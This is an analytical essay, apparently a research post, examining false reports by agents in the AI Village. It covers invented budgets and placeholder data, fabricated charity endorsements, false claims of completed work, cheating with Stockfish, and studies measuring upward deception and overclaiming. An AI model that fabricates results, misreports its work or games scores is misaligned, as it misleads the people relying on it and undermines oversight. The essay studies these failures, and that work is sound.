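The draft post contained a second misreading, which floomf2653 also corrected. After the theft, dozens of Manifold users sent 10 mana each to Opus 4.6, and one sent 5,000. Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, and the users were paying to tell Opus 4.6 to honour its loan. The user who sent 5,000 also asked it to use the money for that purpose. The agents described the payments as the community spontaneously restoring the stolen balance, although on 6 August they had taken the same messages for part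 of the pressure campaign.

This account comes from one viewer, floomf2653, who had been following the Village for only a few days and warns that the times may be slightly off. One passage gives 5 August for GLM-5.2's monitoring, but the link beside it leads to 6 August. Most of the other links carry timestamps within a minute or two of the stated times, so the sequence is easy to check. The explanation of why Opus 4.5 failed to recognize its messages is an inference from that sequence, as is the argument that GLM-5.2's warnings helped persuade Opus 4.6 not to repay the loan.

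AI Digest's profile of Opus 4.5 also calls the alarm "probably a hallucination from missing context". But it says the agent learned this later, possibly from floomf2653's post, so the profile may not be independent confirmation.

### Checking doubts and warnings

In both cases Opus 4.5 had done what it later denied doing, and its lack of memory was poor evidence that it hadn't. According to AI Digest, it had taken about 180,000 actions on its computer and sent more than 9,000 chat messages by mid-November 2026. Its memory file can hold only a tiny part of this, so it will not remember most of its messages, whether or not somebody has broken into its account.

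Opus 4.5 has good reasons to check whether it has finished things. The same profile describes it typing emails without clicking Send and ending sessions before it could confirm the result. One email took it 13 sessions to send. An agent like this would leave many emails unsent if it trusted its memory completely. If it acted on every doubt, it would send duplicates, as Opus 4.5 did on 27 November. It has to look at the Sent folder or the published page, and know what the page would look like if the message were there.

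By 2026 the agents could also search the Village's history, which would have been a quick way to trace the request that Opus 4.5 had relayed to aydi. Kozobarich found that they did not regularly use this search.

Agents need to check a teammate's warning just as they would a claim of success. AI Digest calls Sonnet 4.5 "the village's compulsive verifier", whose alarms are sometimes right and sometimes false. In *GLM-5.2*, AI Digest gives that agent almost the same title and credits it with catching a wrong crisis-hotline number in a teammate's work. An agent's good record is a reason to investigate its warnings, but it can also lead other agents to accept them without checking.

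A game in early 2026 shows how much a confident accusation could sway the group. The agents were building a role-playing game together, and each day every agent secretly rolled a virtual die. An agent that rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the code without the others noticing. DeepSeek-V3.2 turned the irregular spaces in some badly indented code by GPT-5 into the letters E and G, and took the resulting string, EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, for a hidden signature.

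The string contains "EGG" twice, but that means very little. In a random string of 14 letters, each equally likely to be E or G, "EGG" appears at least once about nine times out of ten. Nobody in the group seems to have calculated this. According to AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, the agents voted unanimously to remove an apologetic GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur.

A confident denial could mislead other agents just as well. In the same game, Sonnet 4.5 admitted in a progress update that it had rolled a one. Opus 4.5 noticed at once and said so. According to Kozobarich, Sonnet 4.5 then denied revealing anything and insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped messages, but some agents could not find them and began to doubt the evidence. Opus 4.5 eventually apologized for "amplifying unverified information".

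Opus 4.5 had checked correctly this time but still gave way to Sonnet 4.5, as it had in November. The agents had the right evidence and dropped it because a teammate sounded sure. The denial should have carried even less weight than the November alarm, because a saboteur has an obvious reason to deny being one.

Corrections from the staff did not always work either. The agents voted out another player, a copy of Opus 4.5 running in the programming tool Claude Code, after it had a technical failure. A staff member explained the next day that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that the player had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

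The agents have also caught one another's mistakes. In November 2026, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had started its Twitter project with 236 followers. Claude Opus 5 found the error in what the agents called a cold read, and Sonnet 4.5 corrected the figure to 190, which raised its reported gain from 18 followers to 64. An outside reader named Kira also listed seven errors in one of Opus 4.5's articles, and the agent published a dated correction instead of quietly editing the text.

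On 11 November 2026 the agents began a census of the world's AI agents under rules that made this kind of checking compulsory. Every entry needed a public page and a dated action by the agent being listed, and the agent that found an entry could not approve it. GLM-5.2 became one of the main reviewers. AI Digest describes it comparing quotations with their sources character by character, and admitting when it had looked only at a stored copy of a source.

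## Did the agents know their reports were false?

An agent that makes a false report may believe it because it misread a screen or trusted a teammate. It may also invent a detail without saying so in its reasoning, or it may say there that it will make something up and then do so.

The log helps readers distinguish between honest mistakes, invented claims and deliberate fabrication. An honest mistake usually has a traceable source, and such mistakes should make an agent look worse about as often as they make it look better. If the agent invented a claim, the log will contain no source for it, and the agent's own notes may contradict it. If the agent stated an intent to fabricate, that should appear in the chain-of-thought summaries.

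### Mistakes the agents seem to have believed

The best evidence that agents believed their false reports comes from errors that made them or their teammates look worse, which an agent that only wanted the team to look good would not have reported. In the merchandise contest, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro underestimated their own sales. *The Best Lack All Conviction* quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5's alarm about a "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION", which wrongly reported a teammate's success as a failure.

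Agents also spent time acting on false beliefs. All four agents, including o3, which had brought it up, searched for the mailing list of 93 people. During the games contest, o3 spent 15 hours searching for a spreadsheet that probably never existed. It would have had no reason to search if it had known that, so by then it seems to have believed the spreadsheet existed, whatever it knew when the idea first came up.

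Honest error is a weaker explanation when the agent had just had a chance to learn the truth. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave up on testing a web page and then reported success. Honest error also doesn't easily explain the outreach emails, because every error about Heifer International that Tekofsky quotes made the agents' benefits screener sound better.

### Placeholder data

Placeholder data is an invented name, number or file that stands in for a real one. Programmers routinely use it, for instance entering "Jane Doe" to test a sign-up form, and it misleads nobody as long as everyone knows it is fake.

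The staff once gave o3 a fresh memory file and asked it to open a Twitter account. When it got stuck, it proposed a made-up name and password as the solution. When the staff asked agents with fresh memories to build personal websites, o3 built its site around an invented person called Alex Doe. While Tekofsky was writing about this habit in November 2025, o3 failed to find some data, created "synthetic" data instead, and recorded this in its memory file.

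The Twitter account and Alex Doe are especially useful evidence because o3 had no old notes that could have caused the habit. It must have come from the model or the staff's prompt, and the other agents did not have the same habit.

Tekofsky attributes what happened next to o3 losing the label when it shortened its notes. Suppose o3 cannot find the guest list for an event and writes, "Guest list missing, using 40 synthetic names for now." A few weeks later it shortens the note to "Guest list: 40 names." When it starts a session with the shorter note, it will no longer know that it made the names up, and it will tell its teammates about 40 guests in good faith.

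To test this idea, the staff compared how often o3 and the other models invented placeholder data and then forgot it was fake. Tekofsky reports that o3 did this "a lot" but gives no counts for any model. She offered the explanation as a guess in November, but in her review of the year, published in February 2026, she wrote without qualification that o3 "forgot the data was fake".

The comparison supports the claim that o3 forgot, but it does not show that shortening the notes was the cause. o3 could have left out the label when it first wrote the note, or ignored a label that was still there. A researcher could settle this with the memory notes in the public dataset by following one placeholder from its invention through each later version of the file. If shortening the notes was the cause, o3 should describe the data as fake until the label disappears and as real afterwards. Nobody has published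 such a trace for the 93 contacts, so it is unclear whether o3 ever knew that they were invented.

The explanation also doesn't account for some of o3's falsehoods. When viewers asked who had won the vote on its leadership, o3 announced a victory without looking at the responses, and there was no old placeholder for it to mistake for a result. Tekofsky treats this as part of o3's separate tendency to assume that it owned or led whatever the group was doing and to make up reasons why it should.

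### Two notes about Heifer International

Claude Opus 4.1's memory file recorded both Heifer's rejection of the screener and Sonnet 4.5's claim that Heifer's reply amounted to social proof. The agent therefore had both notes in its prompt whenever it wrote an email. Tekofsky found nothing else in the file to explain what Opus 4.1 later told other charities. She calls this "doublethink", meaning that the agent seemed to hold two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

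The notes may contradict each other less than they seem to. The two agents had heard from different people at Heifer, so Opus 4.1 could have concluded that the charity liked the screener but did not want to use it. In that case, Opus 4.1 could have written in good faith that Heifer had validated the screener.

Opus 4.1 could not have got "deploying globally" from the same notes, because one recorded a rejection and the other, at most, some praise. Honest error can explain its early emails about Heifer, but it must have invented part of the later ones. Tekofsky searched the Claude agents' reasoning for a stated intent to lie or exaggerate and found none.

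Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought contains only one clue about why it invented user numbers for the puzzle game, the phrase "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

This reads like an item in the outline of an email. It gives the purpose of the numbers but not their source, and an honest marketer could write the same line before looking up the real figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never looked them up. The line shows that the agent wanted to persuade the reader, which makes a random slip unlikely, but it does not show that the agent noticed it had no figures. A phrase such as "I'll have to estimate these" would have been much clearer evidence that it had noticed.

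### From no known cases to 64

On 21 November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the staff had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without noticing a "smoking gun", meaning a case where an agent expressed an intent to lie in its chain of thought and then lied.

The claims in the outreach emails and o3's placeholder data led the staff to review 109,000 chain-of-thought summaries. On 2 February 2026, Tekofsky reported that they had found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so. For example, agents reported fake URLs or actions they had never taken.

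That is one case in about 1,700 summaries, or 0.06%. Someone who read 1,000 random summaries would have a 56% chance of seeing no such case, so the November statement was a reasonable description of what the staff had noticed.

The rate of one in 1,700 is per summary of an agent's reasoning, not per report. Agents also reason while they scroll, click and wait for pages to load, and most of these steps involve no report. If only one summary in 20 came just before a report, the 64 cases would be one in 85 of those summaries. That figure would still omit every false report for which the agent stated no intent, including all the known emails about Heifer.

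Nobody has counted the false reports in the Village, so the share that were deliberate is unknown. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, did count false claims. Of 135 agents that pursued a particular option, 41 made false claims in support of it, and 20 of those 41 acknowledged in their reasoning beforehand that the claim was false. Those 20 were about half of the agents that made false claims, but only about 15% of all 135. The Village's share of deliberate false reports could be far lower than half, since its agents had different tasks.

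The 64 cases probably also miss some deliberate fabrication. The staff had only summaries of the agents' reasoning, which could omit a sentence like "I'll just make up a link". A model can also fabricate something without stating its intent. *When Agents Lie*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, addressed this by giving agents a private planning stage before each public announcement in a series of games. It found that agents who acted against their announcements had usually stated the plan to do so in private, in more than 90% of cases under the conditions with the most deception. The Village has no such stage, and its agents often have no reason to write down what they intend.

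Some of the 64 agents may not have meant to deceive anyone. When o3 writes that it will create synthetic data, it expresses an intent to fabricate, but it may expect to label the data as synthetic. Tekofsky uses "intent to fabricate" and "intent to deceive" for the same finding, so a reader would need to see the cases to know how many involved both intents.

AI Digest has not published the cases. Tekofsky does not explain who or what read the summaries, how they recognized an intent, or which models were responsible, and AI Village blog posts included no separate account of the review in the next five months. A language model probably did most of the reading, because reading the summaries at ten seconds each would have taken a person about 300 hours. The staff could then have checked the 64 hits by hand, but working out how many cases the model had missed would have been much harder. It is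 also unclear how the staff chose the summaries. o3 alone took more than 67,000 actions on its computer, so the 109,000 summaries probably cover only part of what the 19 models did.

The review establishes that agents in the Village sometimes knew they were making things up, but a staff experiment suggests they were not very good at planned deception. The experiment was a game with secret saboteurs. According to AI Digest, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fooled the others, and each needed a second attempt. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything. Still, fooling teammates who are looking for a saboteur is harder than getting a false endorsement past a charity.

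### Agents that could not open the file

It is hard to establish what information an agent in the Village had when it made a claim, but experimenters can control this. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that could not be completed as instructed because a tool was broken or information was missing. The prompts did not encourage the models to lie, and a model could be honest simply by reporting the problem.

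The study borrows the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide failures from their superiors. Its definition compares two judgments of the same task, each of which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(record of actions, goal)

Upward deception means that a report makes a task look successful when the record shows that it failed. Like "false report", the term implies nothing about the agent's intent. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted an agent as honest if the agent gave any hint that its material was synthetic.

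| What the researchers arranged | What counted as deceptive | Average over 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | It answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | It answered without mentioning this | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The agent could not open the file, but a similar one was nearby | It used the other file without mentioning the switch | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
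| The agent had no download tool, and a second task depended on the download | It did not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | It did not report the failure | 58.4% | 0–82.5% |

(The study prints 60.7% as the last average, but its figures for the 11 models give 58.4%.)

In the two kinds of download task, agents also wrote a fake version of the missing document and passed it off as the download in 22% and 45% of cases. Some then analysed the fake as if it were real.

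The records show that the agents often had clear evidence of the problem. One agent searched for the dose of a medicine, got the result "Dose found: None", and gave a specific dose anyway. Guo and colleagues conclude that such agents often know they lack the information. The record doesn't quite prove this, because it shows what was in the agent's context but not how the model interpreted it. But it does rule out the memory loss that makes o3's case hard to judge, because the failed search came just before the answer.

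GPT-5 never hid the failure when the document did not exist, but it often wrote a substitute file. This counted as honest because GPT-5 consistently labelled the file as synthetic. A Village agent that wrote such a placeholder would have to keep the label through months of shortened notes, which the study did not test.

Three of the more deceptive models hid the problem less often when the researchers removed the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice. The share of answers that hid it fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An agent that must choose from answers A to D cannot report that it failed to open the file, so some of these agents may have been following the format rather than trying to hide anything. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also reduced deception, but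 25% to 50% of their answers were still deceptive.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 newer models tasks that they could complete, which avoided the possible objection that agents behave strangely when everything they need is broken. They asked the agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and checked which files each agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

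In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents could have avoided both by writing that they had read only some of the files.

Forgetfulness does not easily explain these results. All the files in a task fitted into the model's context, so the agents did not have to rely on shortened notes as they do in the Village. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Losing count might explain missing two files out of fifty, but not forty-five. But the exact rates can't be assumed to hold for other work, because Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

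Two benchmarks from October 2026 describe similar cases. In *AgentDecept*, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota while cleaning a Gmail account and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *DecepEval* found higher rates of deception in all three kinds of task under conditions meant to induce it than under neutral ones. In one example, an agent recognized that its record conflicted with the claim it was about to make, then reported that it had finished revoking a set of credentials. Honest mistakes alone should not become so much more common when agents are given a reason to deceive, although pressure can also make an agent careless.

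Training could explain such reports without any plan to deceive. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. A model trained this way could learn to write convincing reports without learning to reason about whether they are true. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The newer GPT-5.6 models still gave a misleading impression in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so the training did not carry over to this kind of task. Guo and colleagues likewise think that upward deception can arise without an explicit goal of deceiving, because models learn to give answers that look complete and often treat an error message as a minor obstacle.

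### Whether to call them lies

Tekofsky avoids the word "lies" because the agents' intent is unknown. But she also gives the main reason for using it, which is that some of the claims were so self-serving that we would "call foul" if a person had made them, whether or not the person meant to deceive.

People seldom write down that they are about to lie, so we usually infer their intent from what they knew and what they stood to gain. By that standard, Opus 4.1 appears to have lied about Heifer. Calling its claim a hallucination would be misleading, because that word suggests random errors, and the errors in the emails consistently favoured the sender.

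The inference is less reliable for a language model. A person who reads a rejection in the morning and claims an endorsement in the afternoon almost certainly remembers the rejection. A model can have a sentence in its prompt and still write as if it were not there, even when this gains it nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, publicly described itself as isolated after it had received a reply from the staff's help desk. The right fix also depends on whether the agent knew its report was false. Better notes might have stopped o3 from presenting old placeholders as real, but they would not stop an agent that had decided to invent a link.

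Some philosophers avoid the question of intent by defining deception by its effects. *AI deception* quotes two such definitions from 2025. In one, Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from what they would think with all the relevant information and enough time to consider it. This definition covers the emails about Heifer, but also honest mistakes, such as Gemini's complaints about software that worked.

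Dung's definition is narrower. It requires that the behaviour cause false beliefs and that it occur because those beliefs help the entity reach its goals. An entity can have goals in this sense without having a human-like mind. Gemini's complaints would probably not qualify, since they mostly kept it from reaching its goals. The emails about Heifer probably would, because an endorsement helps promote a tool and the agents' errors kept producing endorsements. But the agents may only have been copying the style of promotional emails, in which case the false beliefs would have been a side effect.

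Dung's definition therefore fits the outreach emails better than "lie" or "mistake". A statement can fairly be called a lie when an agent states in its reasoning that something is false and then presents it to somebody as true. Some of the 64 cases very likely meet that standard.

Whether an agent calls a claim a lie doesn't reveal much about whether it knew the claim was false. In *Trilemma*, one agent first reasoned that a claim about the person it represented would contradict the evidence, then decided that making the claim was "not a lie". About half of the agents that misdirected others without making a specific false claim argued in a similar way. The researchers also added an instruction never to lie on the person's behalf, but *Trilemma* reports that about as many agents made false claims with the instruction (30 out of 100) as without it (28 out of 100).

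## Which models made the most false reports

Nobody has published a count of false reports by model. The closest thing to a ranking is a November 2025 post in which Tekofsky named Gemini 2.5 Pro the "Most Honest Village Agent So Far", with the qualification "if we had to call it". Most of the post describes the different ways the agents went wrong. An agent with a bad record on one kind of falsehood often has a good record on another.

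| Kind of falsehood | Agents best known for it | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Invented resources and authority | o3 | o3 took on the jobs that needed a budget, a phone and a contact list |
| Inflated results | Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 skipped most of the contests, so it had few results to inflate |
| Invented endorsements and users | Four Claude agents, GPT-5 | The Claude agents wrote about 300 emails and the others 14 |
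| Working software reported as broken | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The staff did not count this against its honesty |
| Work reported before it existed | DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most of the evidence comes from profiles written by a Claude model |

### o3's inventions and its removal

o3 claimed things and positions that it did not have. Besides the phone, the budget and the mailing list, it claimed Claude Opus 4's account with Typeform, an online survey service. The agents needed to upgrade the account so that they could survey more people, and o3 insisted that it was the owner. The account was at least real, but it belonged to a teammate.

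The difference between o3 and the other models is clearest for placeholder data, which o3 invented even with a fresh memory file. The evidence that only o3 put itself in charge is weaker. Tekofsky wrote that the other agents did not insist on being the central coordinator. But *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro appointing itself team coordinator during the poverty goal of October 2025 and telling a teammate, "Your goal is countermanded". Kozobarich and Horwitz watch the Village as outsiders and call their post an extended observation rather than a rigorous study.

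The staff retired o3 at the end of November 2025. Tekofsky says it had repeatedly spread hallucinated information for months. The staff retire agents that cannot use the Village's tools, such as Grok 4, or that unduly derail the other agents. o3's removal therefore shows how much trouble it caused the other agents, not that it made more false statements than they did. The Claude agents sent false claims to charities and journalists that autumn, and the staff eventually responded with an instruction about unsolicited email.

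o3 could also report its own failures accurately. According to AI Digest, it once overwrote the only copy of an access token, a password that lets one program use another. It told the other agents what it had done and added the mishap to its list of risks. Asked during another goal what held it back, it answered that it tended to blame outside bugs instead of questioning its own approach.

### Inflated results and false bug reports

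The Claude agents have the longest list of inflated results, but they also had the most results to report. Tekofsky judged that they led on nearly every goal in 2025. o3 spent most of the individual contests on spreadsheets and lists of bugs, so she could not tell whether it would have exaggerated its performance, and its shorter list does not show that it was more honest.

When Tekofsky compared the agents, she found no obvious falsehoods from GPT-5 outside its outreach emails, but she warned that falsehoods are hard to catch and that GPT-5 had been around for much less time than most of the others. It had joined on 18 August 2025, so by 21 November it had run for fewer than 300 hours.

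Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro deserves its award depends on what counts as a falsehood. Tekofsky's praise did not cover its bug reports. If false bug reports count, Gemini may have made more false reports than any other agent in 2025. In addition to its complaints during the merchandise contest, it led the agents in documenting 26 bugs during a week-long debugging session, according to Kozobarich and Horwitz. Binksmith told the agents that the problems were mostly user error.

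It is reasonable to treat these reports separately, because Gemini gained nothing from them and often seems to have believed them. An invented endorsement also does more harm to the outsider who receives it than a report of a broken button does to a teammate. But Gemini's reports led other agents to distrust their own computers, so an honesty award that leaves out these reports is little evidence of whether its teammates could rely on what it told them.

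### Hours, messages and seven emails

The agents have also had very different amounts of time to make false reports. The table gives AI Digest's figures for the time 14 agents have had. The figures for agents still in the Village date from November 2026.

| Agent | Time in the Village | Active hours | Chat messages | Messages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | May 2025 | 3 | 103 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May–September 2025 | 220 | 4,899 | 22 |
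| o3 | April–November 2025 | 520 | 7,357 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025–February 2026 | 793 | 12,325 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Since April 2025 | 2,038 | 43,181 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | Since August 2025 | 1,841 | 6,876 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Since September 2025 | 1,493 | 7,202 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | Since November 2025 | 1,586 | 4,862 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Since November 2025 | 1,530 | 9,295 | 6 |
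| GPT-5.2 | Since December 2025 | 1,469 | 10,096 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Since March 2026 | 1,166 | 3,330 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Since March 2026 | 1,207 | 6,428 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Since April 2026 | 976 | 1,103 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Since April 2026 | 1,064 | 3,186 | 3 |

The hours are not entirely certain. In their last memory files, o3 recorded about 587 hours of service and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recorded 928, which is 13% and 17% more than AI Digest's figures. The models may have counted time when the Village was running but they were not active.

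Dividing an agent's known false reports by its hours doesn't give a reliable rate when the only data is one memorable incident in a very short stay. For example, o4-mini invented a master draft in three hours. At that rate, o3 would have produced about 170 such inventions in its 520 hours.

Chat messages are also a poor denominator. Gemini 2.5 Pro posted hundreds of near-identical messages saying it would wait, and these contain few checkable claims. It also posts much less often than it used to. AI Digest gives it 30.2 messages an hour in a comparison with the agents of o3's time, but 1.6 in a later comparison with the agents in its own room. An agent that writes less in the chat will make fewer false reports there even if it is no more truthful, and most of the newer agents write far less than those of spring 2025.

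The outreach emails have the same problem. In the puzzle campaign, most of the Claude agents started making false claims after about five to ten emails. If an agent wrote seven accurate emails and then put a false claim in every later one, it would have no false claims if it stopped at seven. If it continued to 75, the average for the four Claude agents over both campaigns, 91% of its emails would contain a false claim. An agent that started making false claims after five emails instead would have them in 29% of its first seven emails and 93% of all 75.

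Real agents are less regular than this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, all truthful, compared with about 300 from the Claude agents. It may have stopped just before it would have sent a false one.

Seven emails would be too few to show that an agent doesn't make false claims, even if its accuracy did not change over time. An agent that put a false claim into one email in ten would have a 48% chance of writing seven accurate ones. GPT-5's seven emails are more informative because they contained invented endorsements, and even a small sample can show that an agent makes false claims.

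### What a fair comparison would need

The agents also did different work, and controlled experiments suggest that a model's honesty depends a great deal on its task. *When Agents Lie* tested three models in six games and found that the rate at which agents broke their public announcements was "not a fixed model property". The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. GPT-5's record in the Village fits this, since the model was honest about its games but not about the products it promoted.

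Each model's record normally comes from a single agent with its own accumulated notes. The staff made one partial exception by running a second Claude Opus 4.5 in the programming tool Claude Code. According to the AI Village FAQ, they noticed no major difference in competence between the two agents over four months. This suggests that an agent's tools don't greatly affect its competence, but equally competent agents can still differ in how accurately they report their results.

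The agents' records are not independent of one another. When Sonnet 4.5 misread Heifer's rejection, three other Claude agents and GPT-5 also made claims about Heifer. At least some of the five were building on the same mistake, so counting them as five dishonest agents would overstate the evidence.

The staff also give some models different instructions. They remind the Gemini agents to look up a button's coordinates before clicking and to use at most one tool per response. The reminders could prevent some of the misclicks that Gemini 2.5 Pro used to report as bugs.

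The comparison also depends on how closely each model's writing was checked. The staff read the outreach emails closely and checked them against Heifer's replies, but nobody has described a similar check of everything GPT-5 or o3 wrote. Dramatic or strange behaviour also attracts more attention than a routine claim to have tested something. Kozobarich and Horwitz, for example, chose to write about the Gemini agents because they found them dramatic.

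The profiles on AI Digest's agent pages do not solve this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the profile of o3, which calls the agent the team's "essential infrastructure backbone" and does not mention the phone, the mailing list or the leadership vote. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the profiles of the agents still in the Village, which are much more critical. If the newer profiles describe more premature claims, part of the reason may be that a more critical model wrote them.

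Comparing the agents' stated intentions would be no easier. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate, smaller model summarizes the Gemini agents' reasoning. They noticed that the summaries had become relaxed, full of phrases such as "easy peasy", while the agents' chat messages stayed as dramatic as before. If they are right, comparing the Gemini and Claude agents' stated intentions would partly mean comparing the models that summarized their reasoning.

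A better test would give several fresh copies of each model the same task and let each work alone. The staff have run a few goals with a single agent, and Tekofsky writes that one agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. If they repeated the puzzle campaign this way, with simulated recipients, they could require every copy to send 75 emails and compare the models email by email.

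### The claim that late-2025 models were more truthful

Tekofsky concluded in her review of the year that agents from late 2025 "tend to be more truthful" than earlier ones. Her clearest example is GPT-5.2. She wrote that it had not shown two failures of o3, which had regularly hallucinated resources such as a phone or a budget and had abandoned its goals for spreadsheets.

GPT-5.2 joined the Village on 12 December 2025 and had run for about 56 hours over 14 weekdays by the end of the year. Even if the staff also considered January before publishing the review on 2 February, the model had run for only about 144 hours. o3 had been in the Village for a month before it invented the budget. The review therefore gave a fair early impression of GPT-5.2, but it was too soon to say that the model did not have o3's habits.

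The outreach emails are also evidence against the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 arrived in autumn 2025, and both sent false statements to charities and journalists. If "late 2025" means only the models that arrived in November and December, the evidence covers a few weeks. Tekofsky's figures for improvement measure output, not truthfulness. For example, Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches and made 18 museum exhibits, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did 8 of each.

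GPT-5.2's later record does support her example. AI Digest's *GPT-5.2*, a profile written by Claude, calls it the Village's most reliable verifier. While assigned to gain YouTube views, it found that logged-out viewers could not play its videos. It stopped uploading and refused to call any video playable without strict proof. It also publicly withdrew a clean result from a website check after finding that the check had misread compressed data.

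GPT-5.2 still made claims that went too far, though none like o3's claims about a phone. One was a wrong accusation about another agent's work, which it retracted. Its checking also left little time for the goal. In one 28-day period its videos received about 188 views, only one from outside. In its closing report, it admitted that it lacked the headline numbers and said it would rather write "unknown" than imply success.

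GPT-5 now has a longer record too. It has run for 1,841 hours, more than six times as long as when Tekofsky compared the agents. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5*, the model began certifying in late August 2026 that new chapters of Gemini 2.5 Pro's novels were online. Some of the pages it certified turned out to be error pages, and it publicly corrected those reports. The profile mentions no new invented endorsements, but by then GPT-5 also had much less opportunity to invent any because of the rules on outreach.

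### The San Francisco event of June 2026

In June 2026 the staff gave a newer team almost the same job that the agents had struggled with a year earlier. The team was GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On Monday 8 June, Tekofsky asked them to organize an event at a venue in San Francisco. The following Saturday, 15 people came to the AI Village Showcase at The Fold.

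According to AI Digest's goal page, the agents had a venue by the afternoon of the first day. More than 70 people replied that they would come, but only about one in five did. The replies were real ones that people had left on a public invitation page. There is no imaginary budget, phone or mailing list in the story, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote.

However, the agents had no need to invent any of these. The staff gave them a $1,000 budget and a week of help from Larissa Schiavo, who had hosted the reading in 2025 and has experience organizing events. She offered the agents a choice of two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one they picked, and could phone anyone they needed to reach. AI Digest also announced the event in its newsletter, and the number of people planning to come then rose to 37.

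In 2025, o3 invented a budget when the agents had no money, a phone when they could not make calls, and a mailing list when they had nobody to invite. The 2026 team had a real equivalent of each. An agent that would have invented a budget if it had none would have looked honest in 2026, because it had $1,000 to spend.

Schiavo also corrected the agents as they worked, and she visited the venue the day before the event to test the projector, the microphones and the QR codes. In 2025, about an hour before the reading, the agents had sent her a QR code that did not work. Her help makes it impossible to tell how much of the smoother preparation came from better models.

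The agents did some useful checking of their own. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the venue was on 26th Street, not 29th, before the wrong address appeared on every flyer. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, tested the event materials as an imaginary guest called Sam, who was shy, not technical and unwilling to ask for help. It found outdated times on a sign, a broken web page and an activity a guest could not complete alone. Fable 5 missed the event because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US export control directive.

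On the night, an attendee named Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 identified it as a strap or a piece of cloth, and Claude Opus 4.8 described only a white rectangle. These were mistakes about a picture, not false reports of the agents' own actions, but all three models answered confidently when "I can't tell" would have been more accurate.

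The agents were more open afterwards, when a staff member asked each of them for one thing that had gone well and one to improve. Kimi K2.6 wrote that it had missed its cue because it was rewriting its memory. But everyone in the room had noticed the silence, so this was easier to admit than an unsent email.

To compare the models more cleanly, the staff could give a current team the conditions of 2025, with no money, venue or human organizer. They could then see whether the agents reported what they lacked or invented it.

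### False reports by models in 2026

As late as August 2026, the staff wrote that the Gemini models "casually make up data" and that the GPT models had "blatantly cheated from the start". The staff had not caught the Claude models cheating. In a chess tournament, only the Claude agents refused to let Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, choose their moves.

The staff were discussing how models cheat to improve their scores, not how often they make false reports. An agent that admits to using Stockfish has broken a rule but told nobody anything false. The staff gave two examples for the GPT models, o3 on a personality test in 2025 and GPT-5.5 at Wordle in 2026, and published no counts for any family. The Claude models come out as the least prone to cheating, although Claude agents wrote most of the known false emails.

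The remark about invented data does fit a case involving Gemini 3.1 Pro. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes a study of bias in AI evaluators that the agent contributed to. When GPT-5.5 challenged its data, Gemini admitted that it had no way to ask a model to evaluate the 160 items. It had instead written "a synthetic heuristic script based on my known priors", meaning a program that produced the ratings from Gemini's own expectations. This closely resembles o3's placeholder data, except that here a teammate caught the problem and Gemini admitted it.

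The same Claude-written profile calls Gemini 3.1 Pro the agent "most likely to report a victory a little early", but gives rather little evidence for this comparison. One example comes from a goal to beat as many games as possible. Gemini ran a script on an arithmetic quiz and claimed thousands of "completions". The number may have been correct, but the claim was misleading if readers thought that Gemini had beaten thousands of different games.

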